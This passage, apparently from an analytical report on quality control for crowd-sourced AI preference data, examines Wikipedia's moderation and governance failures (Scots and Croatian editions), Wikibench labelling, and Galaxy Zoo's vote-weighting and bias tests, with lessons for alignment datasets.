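Such losses are easy to miss. Joseph describes a fan site whose project manager was proud of its new protections. Hill's team found that the protections had prevented more than 70% of the bad content but had also reduced good content by 20 to 40%, which nobody in the community had noticed. An arena that requires login could lose honest votes in the same way. The remaining votes would look cleaner but wouldn't show who had stopped voting.

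Holding edits for review seems to do less harm. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) studied 17 language editions of Wikipedia, including German, Russian and Arabic, that had installed FlaggedRevs. Under this system, an edit from a new or anonymous contributor waits in a queue while readers see the last approved version. A trusted volunteer then approves, fixes or reverts the edit. Established editors skip the queue. On German Wikipedia, editors gain this right automatically after 300 edits and 30 edit comments.

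The researchers compared the 12 months before installation with the 12 months after, allowing for each edition's existing trend. The number of bad edits visible to readers fell by about 1.8 standard deviations for anonymous contributors and 1.3 overall. The system almost guarantees this result because it hides edits from readers until someone has checked them.

Tran and colleagues found some evidence that, as a side effect, people without accounts contributed less, but the effects on the amount and quality of work were moderate at most. They conclude that fears of major harm to productivity may be overstated. People also didn't edit measurably better when they knew someone would review their edits.

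This is fairly good news for review before publication, but the study had no comparison group of editions without the system, and its one-year window could have missed a slow loss of contributors. It also counted newcomers as having come back if they had just one more editing session within 60 days. Still, waiting plausibly discourages people less than rejection does, because a delay doesn't imply that their work was bad.

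Review takes up volunteers' time. Wikipedia stopped installing FlaggedRevs on more editions in April 2017, partly because of high staffing costs. Review also relies on honest reviewers, and a small edition can lack them if one faction controls it, as happened on Croatian Wikipedia.

### Thanking people for good edits

Most of these systems contact people only when something is wrong. Wikipedia also has a button for privately thanking someone for an edit, and Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026) describes a randomised trial of it. Volunteers in four language editions listed people whose edits deserved thanks, then used an app to thank more than 2,700 of them, both newcomers and experienced editors.

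In the preliminary results, people who received thanks stayed active longer, spent more time editing, and sent 61% more thanks to others. Because thanks were assigned at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of reverts. But the lab doesn't give the size of the effect on retention. Everyone in the trial had also already done something worth thanking, so a friendly message might do less for someone whose first edit has just been reverted.

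An alignment project could easily copy the idea, as long as it thanked people for their effort. Thanking voters for choosing the popular answer would teach them to guess what others like.

Thanks have not reversed the decline in editors. The lab noted in March 2026 that English Wikipedia had passed 7 million articles, but that its number of editors had fallen from the high levels of 20 years ago. Joseph reports that readership has begun to fall too, as search engines place AI answers above links to Wikipedia. This could make recruitment harder, since people usually read the encyclopedia before they think of editing it.

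### Rules on AI-written text

Chatbots can also write articles faster than patrollers can read them. In August 2025 English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete a page without the usual discussion if a language model clearly wrote it and nobody reviewed it. Qualifying signs include remarks addressed to the chatbot's user and references to publications that don't exist.

OpenAssistant similarly searched for leftover chatbot phrases. Invented references are a more useful sign because they show that nobody checked the text, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. They don't help with preference labels, which have no references.

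In March 2026 the editors went further and banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except for basic copy-editing of one's own writing and for translation. Patrollers will struggle to enforce this against someone who carefully corrects a model's output, but that person's articles are less likely to contain the errors that worried the editors.

### Wikibench: labelling by discussion

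Models such as ORES need examples of good and bad edits, and for years volunteers supplied these through a separate website called Wikilabels, which assigned each edit to one person to label alone. Kuo and colleagues built Wikibench so that patrollers could label edits where they already review them, and could discuss the difficult ones.

In Wikibench, a patroller marks whether an edit damages the article and whether the editor acted in good faith. The patroller can also report low confidence and add a note. Wikibench stores this as an individual label, which only its author can change. It also stores a primary label, which is meant to express the group's consensus. The first person's label becomes the primary label, and anyone can then change it or start a discussion. The software never counts votes, because Wikipedia's custom is to settle disputes through argument.

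Twelve editors tried the system on English Wikipedia for a week and labelled 757 edits. Kuo and colleagues offered each editor $150, which some declined, and asked for at least ten labels and three discussions on each of five days. Everyone exceeded the minimum number of labels, and nobody strongly dominated the work. Of the edits added while all 12 were active, 79% received labels from at least two people.

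Discussion was useful when one person knew something the others didn't. One edit added a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee product, and an editor in Italy saw nothing wrong with it. An editor in Singapore explained in a note that the picture contained a company logo and violated copyright, and the editor in Italy changed their mind. In a vote without discussion, two people who had missed the logo would have outvoted the one who saw it.

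The editors also realised that nobody had defined "damaging", after they disagreed about an edit that added more links to a paragraph already full of them. They agreed to count edits that make an article neither better nor worse as not damaging, and added this to the instructions. Collecting more votes would not have solved the problem, because the voters had no agreed definition to apply.

Kuo and colleagues tested Wikibench's labels on 90 edits that volunteers had previously labelled in Wikilabels. The two sets of labels differed for 33 edits. Five other editors discussed those 33 without seeing either set, and their conclusions matched Wikibench's labels more often than Wikilabels'.

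This shows that a group that talks can do better than one person working alone. It doesn't show that discussion beats silent voting, because Wikilabels had only one vote per edit. Three independent votes might have done just as well with much less effort. The five judges also reached their verdicts by discussion, which may have favoured the discussion-based system. A fairer test would give the same edits and the same total working time to groups that vote silently and groups that discuss.

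Silent voting also keeps judgments independent. One participant worried that less experienced editors might follow the "big guys" once they could see who had chosen what. Wikibench partly avoids this. When patrollers first review an edit, they submit their own label before learning whether it differs from the primary one. But people who open an edit's page in the dataset can see everyone's labels before adding theirs. A project could hide other people's labels from each person until they have answered, and keep both the first answer and any later revision.

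Preference data projects could easily collect the same confidence ratings. When people disagree and report low confidence, the item is probably ambiguous, but if they are confident, they more likely have different standards or values. These cases look the same in OpenAssistant's merged rankings and in a plain count of votes for two chatbot answers.

Kuo and colleagues also used the 757 edits to compare ORES with its intended replacement, Revert-Risk. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, developed Revert-Risk and trained it on past reverts instead of volunteers' labels. Its developers had tested both models on past reverts and found Revert-Risk better in almost every scenario. On the Wikibench labels, however, ORES scored higher, at 0.84 to Revert-Risk's 0.79. The score is the chance that a model rates a random damaging edit as riskier than a random harmless one,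 so guessing would score 0.5.

The reversal makes sense because people revert edits for many reasons. In one case, an editor removed vandalism and the vandal kept reverting the repairs. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that the repair would be reverted, but a patroller using it to find vandalism would have suspected the wrong person. The comparison relies on labels from only 12 people, and it may favour ORES, which was trained on answers to much the same questions. Even so, it is a good reason not to treat past behaviour as a record of what people think is right.

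### Undoing a label

Reverting works because a bad edit does most of its damage while it is visible, and readers who see it can remove it. Once a developer has trained on a bad preference label, deleting it from the dataset doesn't change the trained model. The developer would have to retrain without it, and other teams may already have copied the old data. Few people look at individual labels, and someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot can't trace it to a careless label.

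It therefore makes sense for an alignment project to check labels before release, much as FlaggedRevs holds edits for review. Waiting should bother labellers even less than it bothers Wikipedia's newcomers, who want to see their words in an article. The checks also don't need to be as fast as ClueBot NG, since finding a bad label a week before training is as good as finding it within five seconds.

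Deciding what to remove is the harder problem. People can recognise spam in a written prompt, and an attention test can expose random clicking. But a program trained on moderators' past removals could repeat Revert-Risk's mistake by treating an unusual preference as vandalism. Discussion can settle whether a label followed the instructions. When people understand the question and still prefer different answers, the project should keep their individual labels and leave the primary label blank.

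A project can also measure how many good contributors its checks drive away, rather than learning it from researchers years later, as Wikipedia's editors mostly did. It could exempt a small random group of newcomers from the usual warnings and rejections, and keep their labels out of the training data until someone had reviewed them. If the exempt newcomers came back at a much higher rate than the others and their work was just as careful, the checks would be driving away people the project wanted to keep.

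## Scots and Croatian Wikipedia: editions run by a few people

A bad edit is reverted only if someone recognises it and is free to remove it. Undark's *Wikipedia Has a Language Problem. Here's How to Fix It* (2021) argues that crowd checking works only if the crowd is large, diverse and independent. English Wikipedia had more than 120,000 editors in August 2021, according to the article. But Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, many of them tiny, and each edition sets its own rules and chooses its own administrators.

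Scots Wikipedia had thousands of bad articles that hardly anyone was in a position to recognise as bad. Many people did recognise the bad articles on Croatian Wikipedia, but the administrators blocked people who objected.

### Seven years of invented Scots

Scots is a close relative of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. For years, the most prolific writer on Scots Wikipedia was an American teenager who didn't speak it. Verdict, a technology news site, reports that he made more than 100,000 edits between 2013 and 2020, or about 39 a day. (Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) has him starting around 2008, but someone who was still a teenager in 2020 would have been eight at most.)

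He took English articles and replaced individual words, apparently with the help of an online dictionary, but kept the English grammar. Mental Floss reprints one such article, in which a village is larger than a hamlet but "smawer than a toun".

He created nearly 23,000 articles this way. That was probably about 40% of the edition, which had about 55,000 articles in 2018, though news reports called it a third. When one person has a 40% share, the effective number of contributors is at most 1/0.4², or about 6, however many other people take part.

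He seems to have meant well. When people told him in 2020 that his Scots was poor, he apologised and stopped editing (The Signpost, *News and notes*, 2020). He was also an administrator, but nobody seems to have accused him of misusing those powers.

The usual checks failed because they depended on readers who knew Scots. Mental Floss puts the whole community at 10 to 20 administrators and editors, and only one other administrator was active when the story broke. Wikipedia's tools for catching vandalism look for things like insults and deleted paragraphs, and these articles contained neither. Having three people review each article, as OpenAssistant did with its messages, would have helped only if at least one of them read Scots well, since reviewers who don't know the language will all accept the same wrong words.

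Scots speakers had complained for years, but people had ridiculed the edition since before he arrived. In 2008 a newspaper's literary editor called it convoluted at best and a parody at worst, and a politician called it a cheap attempt at creating a language. Another Wikipedia editor once proposed closing it because they thought it was a practical joke. Editors used to mockery of written Scots in general could easily have overlooked a complaint that these particular articles weren't Scots.

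The Scots Language Centre's *Anent the Scots Wikipedia an Sunday's editathon* recounts that Ryan Dempsey, a reader from Ulster, described the problem on Reddit on 25 August 2020. News outlets reported it almost immediately.

The repair began within days. Thomas (2020), who worked at Wikimedia UK, a charity that supports Wikipedia's volunteers, describes it in *Scots Wiki*. The community appointed new administrators who spoke Scots, started reviewing the articles and held a two-day editing event at the end of August, with separate tasks for people whose Scots was weak. The director of the Scots Language Centre put an eight-hour introductory course online for free. A new Facebook group for editors soon had more than 100 members, several times the size of the old community.

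Much of the repair was deletion. Wikipedia records who made each edit, so editors could find all of his work. They discussed having a bot roll back the affected articles in bulk and eventually deleted most of them, and the edition shrank to about 40,000 articles in 2021. In late November 2026 it had about 34,000 articles and three administrators, so it still depends on very few people.

Thomas also objects to the personal attacks on the teenager. A project that lets a volunteer work for seven years without useful feedback is at least partly responsible for the result. A competent reader could have told him in 2013 what he learned in 2020, and he might then have studied the language or chosen other work.

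### A decade of control on Croatian Wikipedia

In June 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment of Croatian Wikipedia by an anonymous outside expert. The expert concluded that a group of administrators had held undue control from at least 2011 to 2020 and had intentionally distorted articles to match the views of Croatia's radical right. The expert called this "project capture", by analogy with state capture, in which a private group takes over a government's institutions.

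The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustaša regime ran during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian version called it a "collection and labor camp". It gave the low death tolls offered by known deniers the same weight as historians' estimates.

Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, reconstruct how the group took over. They interviewed 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who work across Wikipedia. The founders of Croatian Wikipedia became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of the new administrators was practically the only active bureaucrat, a user who can appoint and remove administrators. Another formed a circle of allies who agreed on their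 positions in private chats and then presented them on the site as a united view.

The group also controlled investigations into its own conduct. Checkusers are volunteers who can see accounts' technical data, including IP addresses, to detect when one person is running several accounts. According to one interviewee, the second administrator installed two friendly checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data to try to clear himself.

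Such data mattered because the group relied on fake accounts. Investigators tied about 80 of them to its leader, who used the name Kubura. In 2014 fewer than two dozen people made over 100 edits a month on Croatian Wikipedia, so his accounts outnumbered these contributors by more than three to one. According to Kharazian and colleagues, the group commonly used fake accounts to rig administrator elections.

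Few written rules constrained the group. Even in June 2021, the page on administrators had no procedure for removing one who abused the role. The edition had not adopted a policy on blocking, so administrators could block critics more or less as they liked. One interviewee remembers an editor being blocked for hate speech after pointing out the far-right bias. Others describe administrators deleting new material, particularly on LGBT subjects, over small points of language or style, and many editors gave up and left.

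*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) traces editors' complaints back to about 2007 and news coverage to 2010. In 2013 the Croatian education minister told students not to use Croatian Wikipedia. But the Wikimedia Foundation rarely intervenes in how an edition governs itself, and complaints to the wider volunteer community went on for years without resolving the problem. According to Undark, the Foundation began to act only in 2020. Jan Eissfeldt, its head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

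Volunteers did most of the work of ending the capture. In November 2020 editors banned Kubura from all of Wikipedia after a discussion open to every edition, and by March 2021 other members of the group had lost their powers. New administrators began rewriting articles and drafting the missing rules, and editors who had left started to return. The expert warned that the banned administrators might come back under new names, and suggested choosing administrators jointly with the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, or even merging the four editions.

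Between 2020 and early 2022, more than 200 people made at least five edits each month. By July 2024 that number had fallen to about 135, slightly below the roughly 150 active editors of 2014, when the group was firmly in charge. The number of active editors is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a few people control a project.

### When a small core helps

The Foundation's expert partly blamed the split of 2003, when Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian speakers began to form separate editions. This let people sort themselves by political outlook and left each edition with a narrower range of views. Kharazian and colleagues consider the explanation incomplete, because Serbian Wikipedia came from the same split, had a similar number of readers and seemed just as attractive to nationalists, yet nobody captured it.

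Serbian Wikipedia also began with a small core, mostly educated professionals, many of them academics, but according to one of its founders, this core gave its power away. Anyone who stayed and edited for a month could become an administrator, and after two months, a bureaucrat. The administrators ended up politically mixed, with about as many liberals as right-wingers by one editor's estimate. Kharazian and colleagues connect this mix with an earlier finding by Shi and colleagues that politically polarised teams write better articles on political and social topics than like-minded teams do.

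Serbian Wikipedia handed out powers after a month, which could have let hostile users in, but it also had detailed rules on what administrators may do and how to remove them. To vote in an administrator's election, an account must be at least three months old and have made a minimum number of recent edits, which makes it harder to rig the result with fake accounts. A local non-profit, Wikimedia Serbia, also brought the edition more outside attention through its public work.

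From this comparison, Kharazian and colleagues propose that the risk of capture is highest when a project is worth capturing, its core is closed to newcomers, and it runs on personal relationships instead of written rules. Either openness or formal rules alone would lower the risk to medium. This is plausible, but it rests on two main cases and on people's memories of events up to 18 years earlier. The founder who credits the open policy is also praising his or her own decision. Size may also have helped Serbian Wikipedia, since Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian 4.9 million. From 2016 on, Serbian Wikipedia averaged 318 active editors a month and Croatian 181, though the capture probably caused part of that gap.

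A project run by a small core can be healthy, since somebody has to start it and do the dull work. Kharazian and colleagues cite Shaw and Hill's finding that most volunteer projects become more oligarchic over time, as early leaders consolidate their power, but few of these projects end up like Croatian Wikipedia. Leaders can also have legitimate reasons to talk privately, such as collecting evidence about an abusive user. One interviewee with long experience of misconduct cases thinks that cliques do little harm on mature editions, where other people already hold enough power to resist them.

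A project can't infer skill from volume unless somebody competent has been checking the work. Heavy contributors are often the most skilled, because practice usually makes people better and those who are bad at a task tend to give up, but practice helps much less without correction. The Scots editor had more practice than almost anyone on his edition, and after 100,000 edits his articles still used English grammar.

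### How bad articles reach language models

Developers routinely train language models on Wikipedia, which is free, well organised and available in hundreds of languages. Wikipedia is a small part of the text available in English, but it can be a large part in a language with little other writing online. One person's 23,000 articles in such a language could noticeably affect what a model learns.

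A developer who downloaded Scots Wikipedia in early 2020, before the deletions, still has the invented Scots unless someone has replaced the file. Programs that sort web pages by language are also often trained on Wikipedia. A program trained on these articles could label other English text with a few swapped words as Scots and reject real Scots, which would then be missing from the next training set.

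Software can fill a small edition much faster than a person can. The Signpost's *In the media* (2020) notes that Gizmodo's coverage of the Scots case also raised concerns about Cebuano Wikipedia. That edition, in a language of the Philippines, is one of the largest by number of articles, and a bot generated most of them. Translation software now lets anyone produce fluent-looking articles in a language they can't read. If the translations are poor and nobody corrects them, the next translation model may be trained on them and repeat the mistakes.

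English Wikipedia's ban on AI-written articles won't prevent this, since it exempts translation and doesn't apply to other editions. A small edition that adopted a stricter rule would still need fluent readers to enforce it.

Slanted articles like the one on Jasenovac may be harder to filter out than bad Scots. The article is in fluent Croatian and cites sources, so a filter for language quality would keep it. A developer could compare it with the versions in other languages, which called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp, but would first have to know which articles to check.

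### Warning signs that a dataset project could measure

The top-k share is the easiest sign to calculate, but a project should calculate it separately for each language and topic, because someone who writes 40% of the Scots text will account for only a small share of a 65-language dataset. It should cover decisions as well as text. On Croatian Wikipedia, the share of blocks and appointments made by the three most active administrators would probably have been more revealing than their share of the articles.

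A project can measure the overlap between authors and reviewers as the share of approvals that come from the ten most active authors. In a language with three volunteers, this share will be 100% even if all three are excellent, so a high share doesn't prove anything is wrong. It means the approvals are weak evidence of quality until an outsider has read a sample.

Tracking who leaves after disputes could distinguish capture from an ordinary shortage of people. Some people normally leave after a rejection, but if nearly everyone who appeals a decision in one language soon leaves or loses their account, and this doesn't happen in other languages, someone outside that language's group should investigate. Preference data needs this check most because when people with unpopular tastes leave, the remaining raters agree with each other more, and a project that measures quality by agreement would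 record an improvement.

Finally, a project can record when someone outside the core group last audited each language. A small random sample is enough to find a problem like the Scots one. If 40% of the articles are bad, a random sample of ten will include at least one bad article more than 99% of the time, though the auditor needs to read Scots to recognize it.

The same method could easily miss capture. In a 2011 study of Croatian Wikipedia, Kubelka and Šoštarić had 24 subject experts assess 250 randomly chosen articles. The experts judged 91% to be neutral and only 2% clearly not. The worst distortion may have come later, but most articles in any encyclopedia are also about subjects like chemistry and football, which a nationalist has little reason to distort. If 2% of articles are slanted, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 82% of the time. An auditor looking for capture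 should therefore choose the most disputed topics and also read the work of people the core group has rejected or banned.

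## Galaxy Zoo: many independent answers to one question

Galaxy Zoo has asked the public to sort pictures of galaxies by shape since July 2007. For most of its history, about 40 people have looked at each picture, whereas the smallest Wikipedia editions have too few people to catch one another's mistakes. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers answer separately, and the project counts their votes.

A galaxy's shape is mostly a matter of fact, so astronomers could compare the volunteers' answers with their own and test which mistakes go away with more votes.

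### From clicks to a catalogue

*Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) describes the first round. A telescope survey had produced pictures of 893,212 galaxies, far too many for astronomers to sort by eye. Volunteers read a short tutorial, then sorted 15 example galaxies, and could start if they got more than 11 right. The team kept the entry requirement low to attract as many people as possible.

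The site then showed one random galaxy at a time, with six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral, merger, and star or don't know. More than 100,000 people made over 40 million classifications, a mean of about 38 per galaxy.

The team cleaned the data in two simple steps. The site chose galaxies at random, so nobody should have seen the same few repeatedly, but 36 accounts had classified two or more galaxies over five times each, probably because of a script or a browser fault. The team deleted all classifications from those accounts. It also kept only one vote per person per galaxy. Together, these steps removed about 4% of the data.

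The team then calculated vote fractions, the share of voters who chose each answer. If 30 of 38 people call a galaxy elliptical, its elliptical fraction is 0.79. A galaxy entered the "clean" sample if one answer had at least 80% of the vote, so this one would fall just short. Unlike OpenAssistant's merged rankings, a vote fraction shows whether a result was narrow or unanimous.

Clean classifications mostly matched those of professionals. Lintott and colleagues checked 682 clean ellipticals against a catalogue by three experts, who had classed 92% of them as ellipticals or the similar lens-shaped galaxies. Nearly all the others had a visible disc, a feature the volunteers' instructions had never mentioned. In another catalogue, one researcher had recorded the direction of rotation of about 2,800 spirals. The volunteers disagreed with him on ten, and a second look showed that he had been wrong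 each time.

These comparisons leave out the hard cases, though. The three experts had classified 2,275 galaxies, but only 1,300 of them had strong enough agreement among volunteers to enter the clean sample, so the results are weak evidence about the other 43%.

### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each person is right 80% of the time, and people's mistakes are independent. A majority of three people is right if all three are right (probability 0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so it is right 89.6% of the time. A majority of nine is right 98.0% of the time.

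Now suppose 10% of the pictures mislead everybody. If each person is right 88.9% of the time on the remaining pictures, individual accuracy is still 80%, but extra votes help much less.

| Number of votes | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, 10% of pictures fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| 39 | over 99.99% | 90.0% |

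When volunteers make the same mistakes, accuracy never rises above 90%, however many people vote. The misleading pictures also get unanimous votes, so they look like the most reliable entries in the catalogue. OpenAssistant's three-person reviews have the same weakness when all three reviewers miss the same problem.

Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. If each person is right 60% of the time and mistakes are independent, the majority vote of 39 people is right about 90% of the time. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 10% of the time, so adding voters makes the result less accurate.

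When people are asked for their preferences, those in the minority haven't made a mistake, and extra votes mainly make the estimate of the split more precise.

### The mirror test

Spiral galaxies should appear to rotate clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, unless the universe has a preferred direction. The researcher who classified about 2,800 spirals had reported signs of such a direction. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) looked for the same signs in the much larger clean sample. They found 18,471 anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise ones, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

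A few vandals could not have caused the excess of anticlockwise votes, because each person had one vote per galaxy and volunteers in general clicked the anticlockwise button more often. To test whether anticlockwise spirals really were more common, the team put altered copies of 91,303 pictures on the site. Some were mirror images, and others were black-and-white versions that kept the original orientation. Mirroring reverses a spiral's direction, so if the excess was real, the mirrored pictures should have shown more clockwise spirals.

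| Average share of the vote | Clockwise | Anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Original orientation | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Mirrored | 5.6% | 5.9% |

After mirroring, the excess stayed on the anticlockwise side, so it came from the volunteers or the website rather than the galaxies themselves. In a random sample, 839 clockwise and 923 anticlockwise spirals met the 80% threshold in their original orientation. When Land and colleagues required a galaxy to meet the threshold both before and after mirroring, 739 of each remained.

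Individual clean labels were still almost certainly right. The bias only made it a little easier for an anticlockwise spiral to reach the 80% threshold. The team corrected for this by lowering the clockwise threshold to 78%, which brought the counts to 18,467 and 18,471. It never found the cause, but people may recognise anticlockwise patterns more easily, or the design of the page may have influenced them. *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding* (2016) shows that the excess appears even among galaxies with hardly any sign of spiral arms.

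The black-and-white copies mattered because volunteers' behaviour changed from month to month. Lintott and colleagues found that people classified more carefully during the bias study, perhaps because they knew about it. Comparing the mirrored pictures with older votes would have mixed the effect of this extra care with the effect of mirroring.

A project can run the equivalent check on preference data by showing the same two answers in both orders, to different people during the same period. Suppose answer A wins 60% of the time on the left and 52% on the right. Its average win rate is 56%, and being on the left adds about 4 percentage points to that. Randomising the order cancels this bias across many votes, but a project has to record the order to measure the bias.

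Here it makes more sense to keep all the votes and average over the two orders than to require the same winner in both, as Land and colleagues did with their 739 pairs. Many of the comparisons that fail that test would be close calls, and a reward model has to be trained on close calls to learn when two answers are about equally good.

The mirror test works well because mirroring changes one thing and researchers know how the correct answer should change. Style effects on chatbot votes are harder to test this way, because an answer that loses votes when its bold text is removed may actually be harder to read.

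Correcting some shared mistakes requires outside knowledge. Distant galaxies look small and dim, so their spiral arms blur and people call them smooth. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013), a second round with more detailed questions about 304,122 galaxies, corrected for this by assuming that galaxies of the same true size and brightness have the same mix of shapes at any distance. Experts and software have the same difficulty, so comparing volunteers' answers with theirs might not have revealed the problem.

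### Giving less weight to people who disagree

Galaxy Zoo also tried to reduce the influence of unreliable volunteers. The second round gave each vote a consistency score. For every possible answer, the score takes the answer's vote fraction f if the person chose it and 1 − f if the person didn't, then averages these numbers. Willett and colleagues give an example in which three answers have 70%, 20% and 10% of the vote:

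- A vote for the most popular answer scores (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.8.
- A vote for the next one scores (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.9)/3 = 0.467.
- A vote for the least popular one scores (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4.

A person's consistency κ is the average over all their votes, and it determines their weight w:

w = min(1, (κ/0.6)^8.5)

Volunteers with a consistency of 0.6 or more got full weight. Below that, the weight fell steeply, to 0.12 at 0.467 and 0.03 at 0.4. The team recalculated the vote fractions with these weights, updated the weights, and repeated both steps until the values converged. About 95% of volunteers kept full weight, and about 1% ended up with almost none.

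The weighting made little difference to the results. The least consistent volunteers had classified fewer than ten galaxies each on average, so there was little to remove. Land and colleagues got much the same results with and without weights in the first round. *Galaxy Zoo* (2016), the report on a later round with Hubble telescope images, also describes a minimal overall effect. In that round, visitors who hadn't logged in received full weight, because a related project had found them about as consistent as registered users. This finding is mildly encouraging for an anonymous site such as compar:IA.

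A change to the questions did more to reduce one kind of careless work. In earlier rounds, answering "star or artifact" took volunteers straight to the next galaxy, and a few people chose it hundreds of times, perhaps to see more pictures or raise their totals. For the Cosmic Dawn round, the team added a follow-up question to that answer (*Galaxy Zoo*, 2025). The behaviour disappeared, and the team dropped weighting because it would have affected only 0.8% of logged-in volunteers. A site collecting preference data could likewise check whether its "tie" button is the quickest way to the next task.

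Applied to preferences, the same formula could penalise people with a stable minority taste while leaving random clicking uncorrected. Suppose 60% of people always prefer detailed answers and 40% always prefer short ones. When everyone chooses between a detailed answer and a short one, people in the majority have a consistency of 0.6 and keep full weight, while those in the minority have a consistency of 0.4 and get a weight of 0.03. One round of weighting turns the 60–40 split into about 98–2, and the next removes the minority almost completely. If the 40% of votes for short answers came instead from random clicking that everyone did equally often, everyone would get the same weight and the split would stay at 60–40.

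Dawid and Skene's 1979 method is a more general way to estimate reliability without known answers. It starts with a rough guess at each answer, such as the majority response. It then estimates how often each person gives each response when a particular answer is true, and uses these rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be true. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

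For a question with two equally common answers, a person who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the first person can outvote five people like the second. Weighting votes this way can be very useful for factual labels. Even votes from a person who always confuses two buttons can help, because a negative weight turns each vote into evidence for the opposite answer.

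That feature is harmful when the labels are preferences. The method assumes that each question has one true answer, so it would score the people who like short answers as almost always wrong and count their votes for the short answer as evidence that the detailed one is better.

Lintott and colleagues similarly warned that their own weights favour the majority even when the majority is wrong. Weighting also makes the data look better than it is, because reducing the weight of people who disagree increases agreement. In the first round, it raised the number of clean ellipticals from 184,743 to 219,326, although nobody had looked at the galaxies again.

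Repeating items, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, doesn't favour the majority, because each person's answers are compared only with their own. Galaxy Zoo discards repeat votes, which makes sense when it wants independent opinions about a galaxy, but a preference project should keep them.

### A small core and no league table

Galaxy Zoo led to Zooniverse, a site that now hosts volunteer projects in many fields. Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, followed seven of these projects for their first 180 days. The projects attracted 100,386 people, who gave nearly 130,000 hours, but the most active 10% did 71% to 88% of the work, depending on the project, and 79% on average.

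Only 27% of volunteers came back after their first day, but they made 85% of the classifications. Among volunteers with at least seven active days, the average break between visits grew from about five days after the first visit to about eight days before the seventh. New recruits did not make up for the losses, though newsletters and press coverage produced short bursts of activity. The most active volunteers worked about 14% faster per item than others, an advantage they gained mostly with practice.

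This skew does less harm in Galaxy Zoo than it would in most preference datasets. A volunteer who had classified every galaxy in the first round would have cast one of about 38 votes on each, or 2.6%. In Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and casts the only vote on the answers. If 10% of visitors cast 79% of the votes there, they would decide 79% of the comparisons. Having several people judge each item limits each person's influence, though it doesn't help much if the core contributors have similar tastes.

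Galaxy Zoo launched with a league table of its ten most prolific volunteers and dropped it within two months. Darch (2014), who interviewed 27 scientists, engineers and volunteers for *Managing the Public to Manage Data*, reports several reasons. The table rewarded speed over care and attracted people who wrote programs to submit random classifications. The team also worried that it made people who classified only a few galaxies feel that their work didn't count, and it wanted many independent people rather than a few very busy ones. Afterwards, the project credited all volunteers equally, and when a talk had room for only a few names, each volunteer had the same chance of appearing.

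These reasons are sensible, but the interviews mostly record what the team believed. Darch has no figures comparing quality or skew before and after the change. One team member told him that the data came from people who had classified about 100 galaxies, not a million. As a claim about volume, this is doubtful. The first round averaged about 400 classifications per person, while the most common total was about 30, so heavy contributors must have supplied much of the data. Zooniverse relies mainly on people's interest in the subject, and contributions to its projects are still very skewed, so dropping a league table probably isn't enough to spread the work evenly.

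Darch doesn't reject scores altogether. Competition helps in Foldit, a game about folding proteins, because a better score means a better scientific result, but a preference task has no such measure.

A more careful appeal can also attract fewer volunteers. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* reports a randomised experiment on Zooniverse. According to an earlier version, *Research as Leisure*, telling people about the value of the result, or of the labour it needed, made them less likely to take part but improved the quality of the contributions. The researchers think the information helped people judge whether the task suited them. This trade-off might not be worthwhile for a project that trains on preferences if the people who decline have different tastes from those who take part.

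### Project RISE: seven people and four gold questions

*Project RISE* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) asked people near Pittsburgh to spot industrial smoke in short video clips. Residents wanted evidence of pollution, and the researchers wanted to train software to recognise it. The task was hard because steam looks much like smoke. Most volunteers had attended a three-hour workshop, and the website also had an interactive tutorial.

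The site showed 16 clips on a page, including four gold questions that a researcher had already labelled. It accepted the page only if the volunteer got all four right. Each set of four contained at least one clip with smoke and one without, so marking everything the same way always failed. Random guessing passed about 7% of the time. At least two volunteers judged each clip, and a third broke ties.

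The rule is strict. If mistakes are independent, someone who is right on 95% of clips will pass 81% of the time, but someone who is right on 80% will pass only 41% of the time. Each failure also discards 12 other labels, most of them probably correct. A project with few volunteers might instead keep the labels and use the gold questions to estimate each person's accuracy.

Over a year, 60 volunteers had at least one page accepted. Seven of them (12%) supplied 86% of the accepted pages. The published averages and spreads imply that the effective number of contributors was only about three. These seven were also the most accurate group, with 86% of their pages accepted, compared with 69% for the next group and 26% for the least successful.

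Hsu and colleagues then compared the volunteers with paid workers on 720 clips, treating researchers' labels as correct. The filtered group in the table excludes paid workers who passed 30% or less of their pages. The F-score combines the other two columns into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| | Smoke reports that were right | Smoky clips found | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 98% | 83% | 0.90 |
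| Filtered paid workers | 94% | 89% | 0.91 |
| All paid workers | 93% | 83% | 0.88 |

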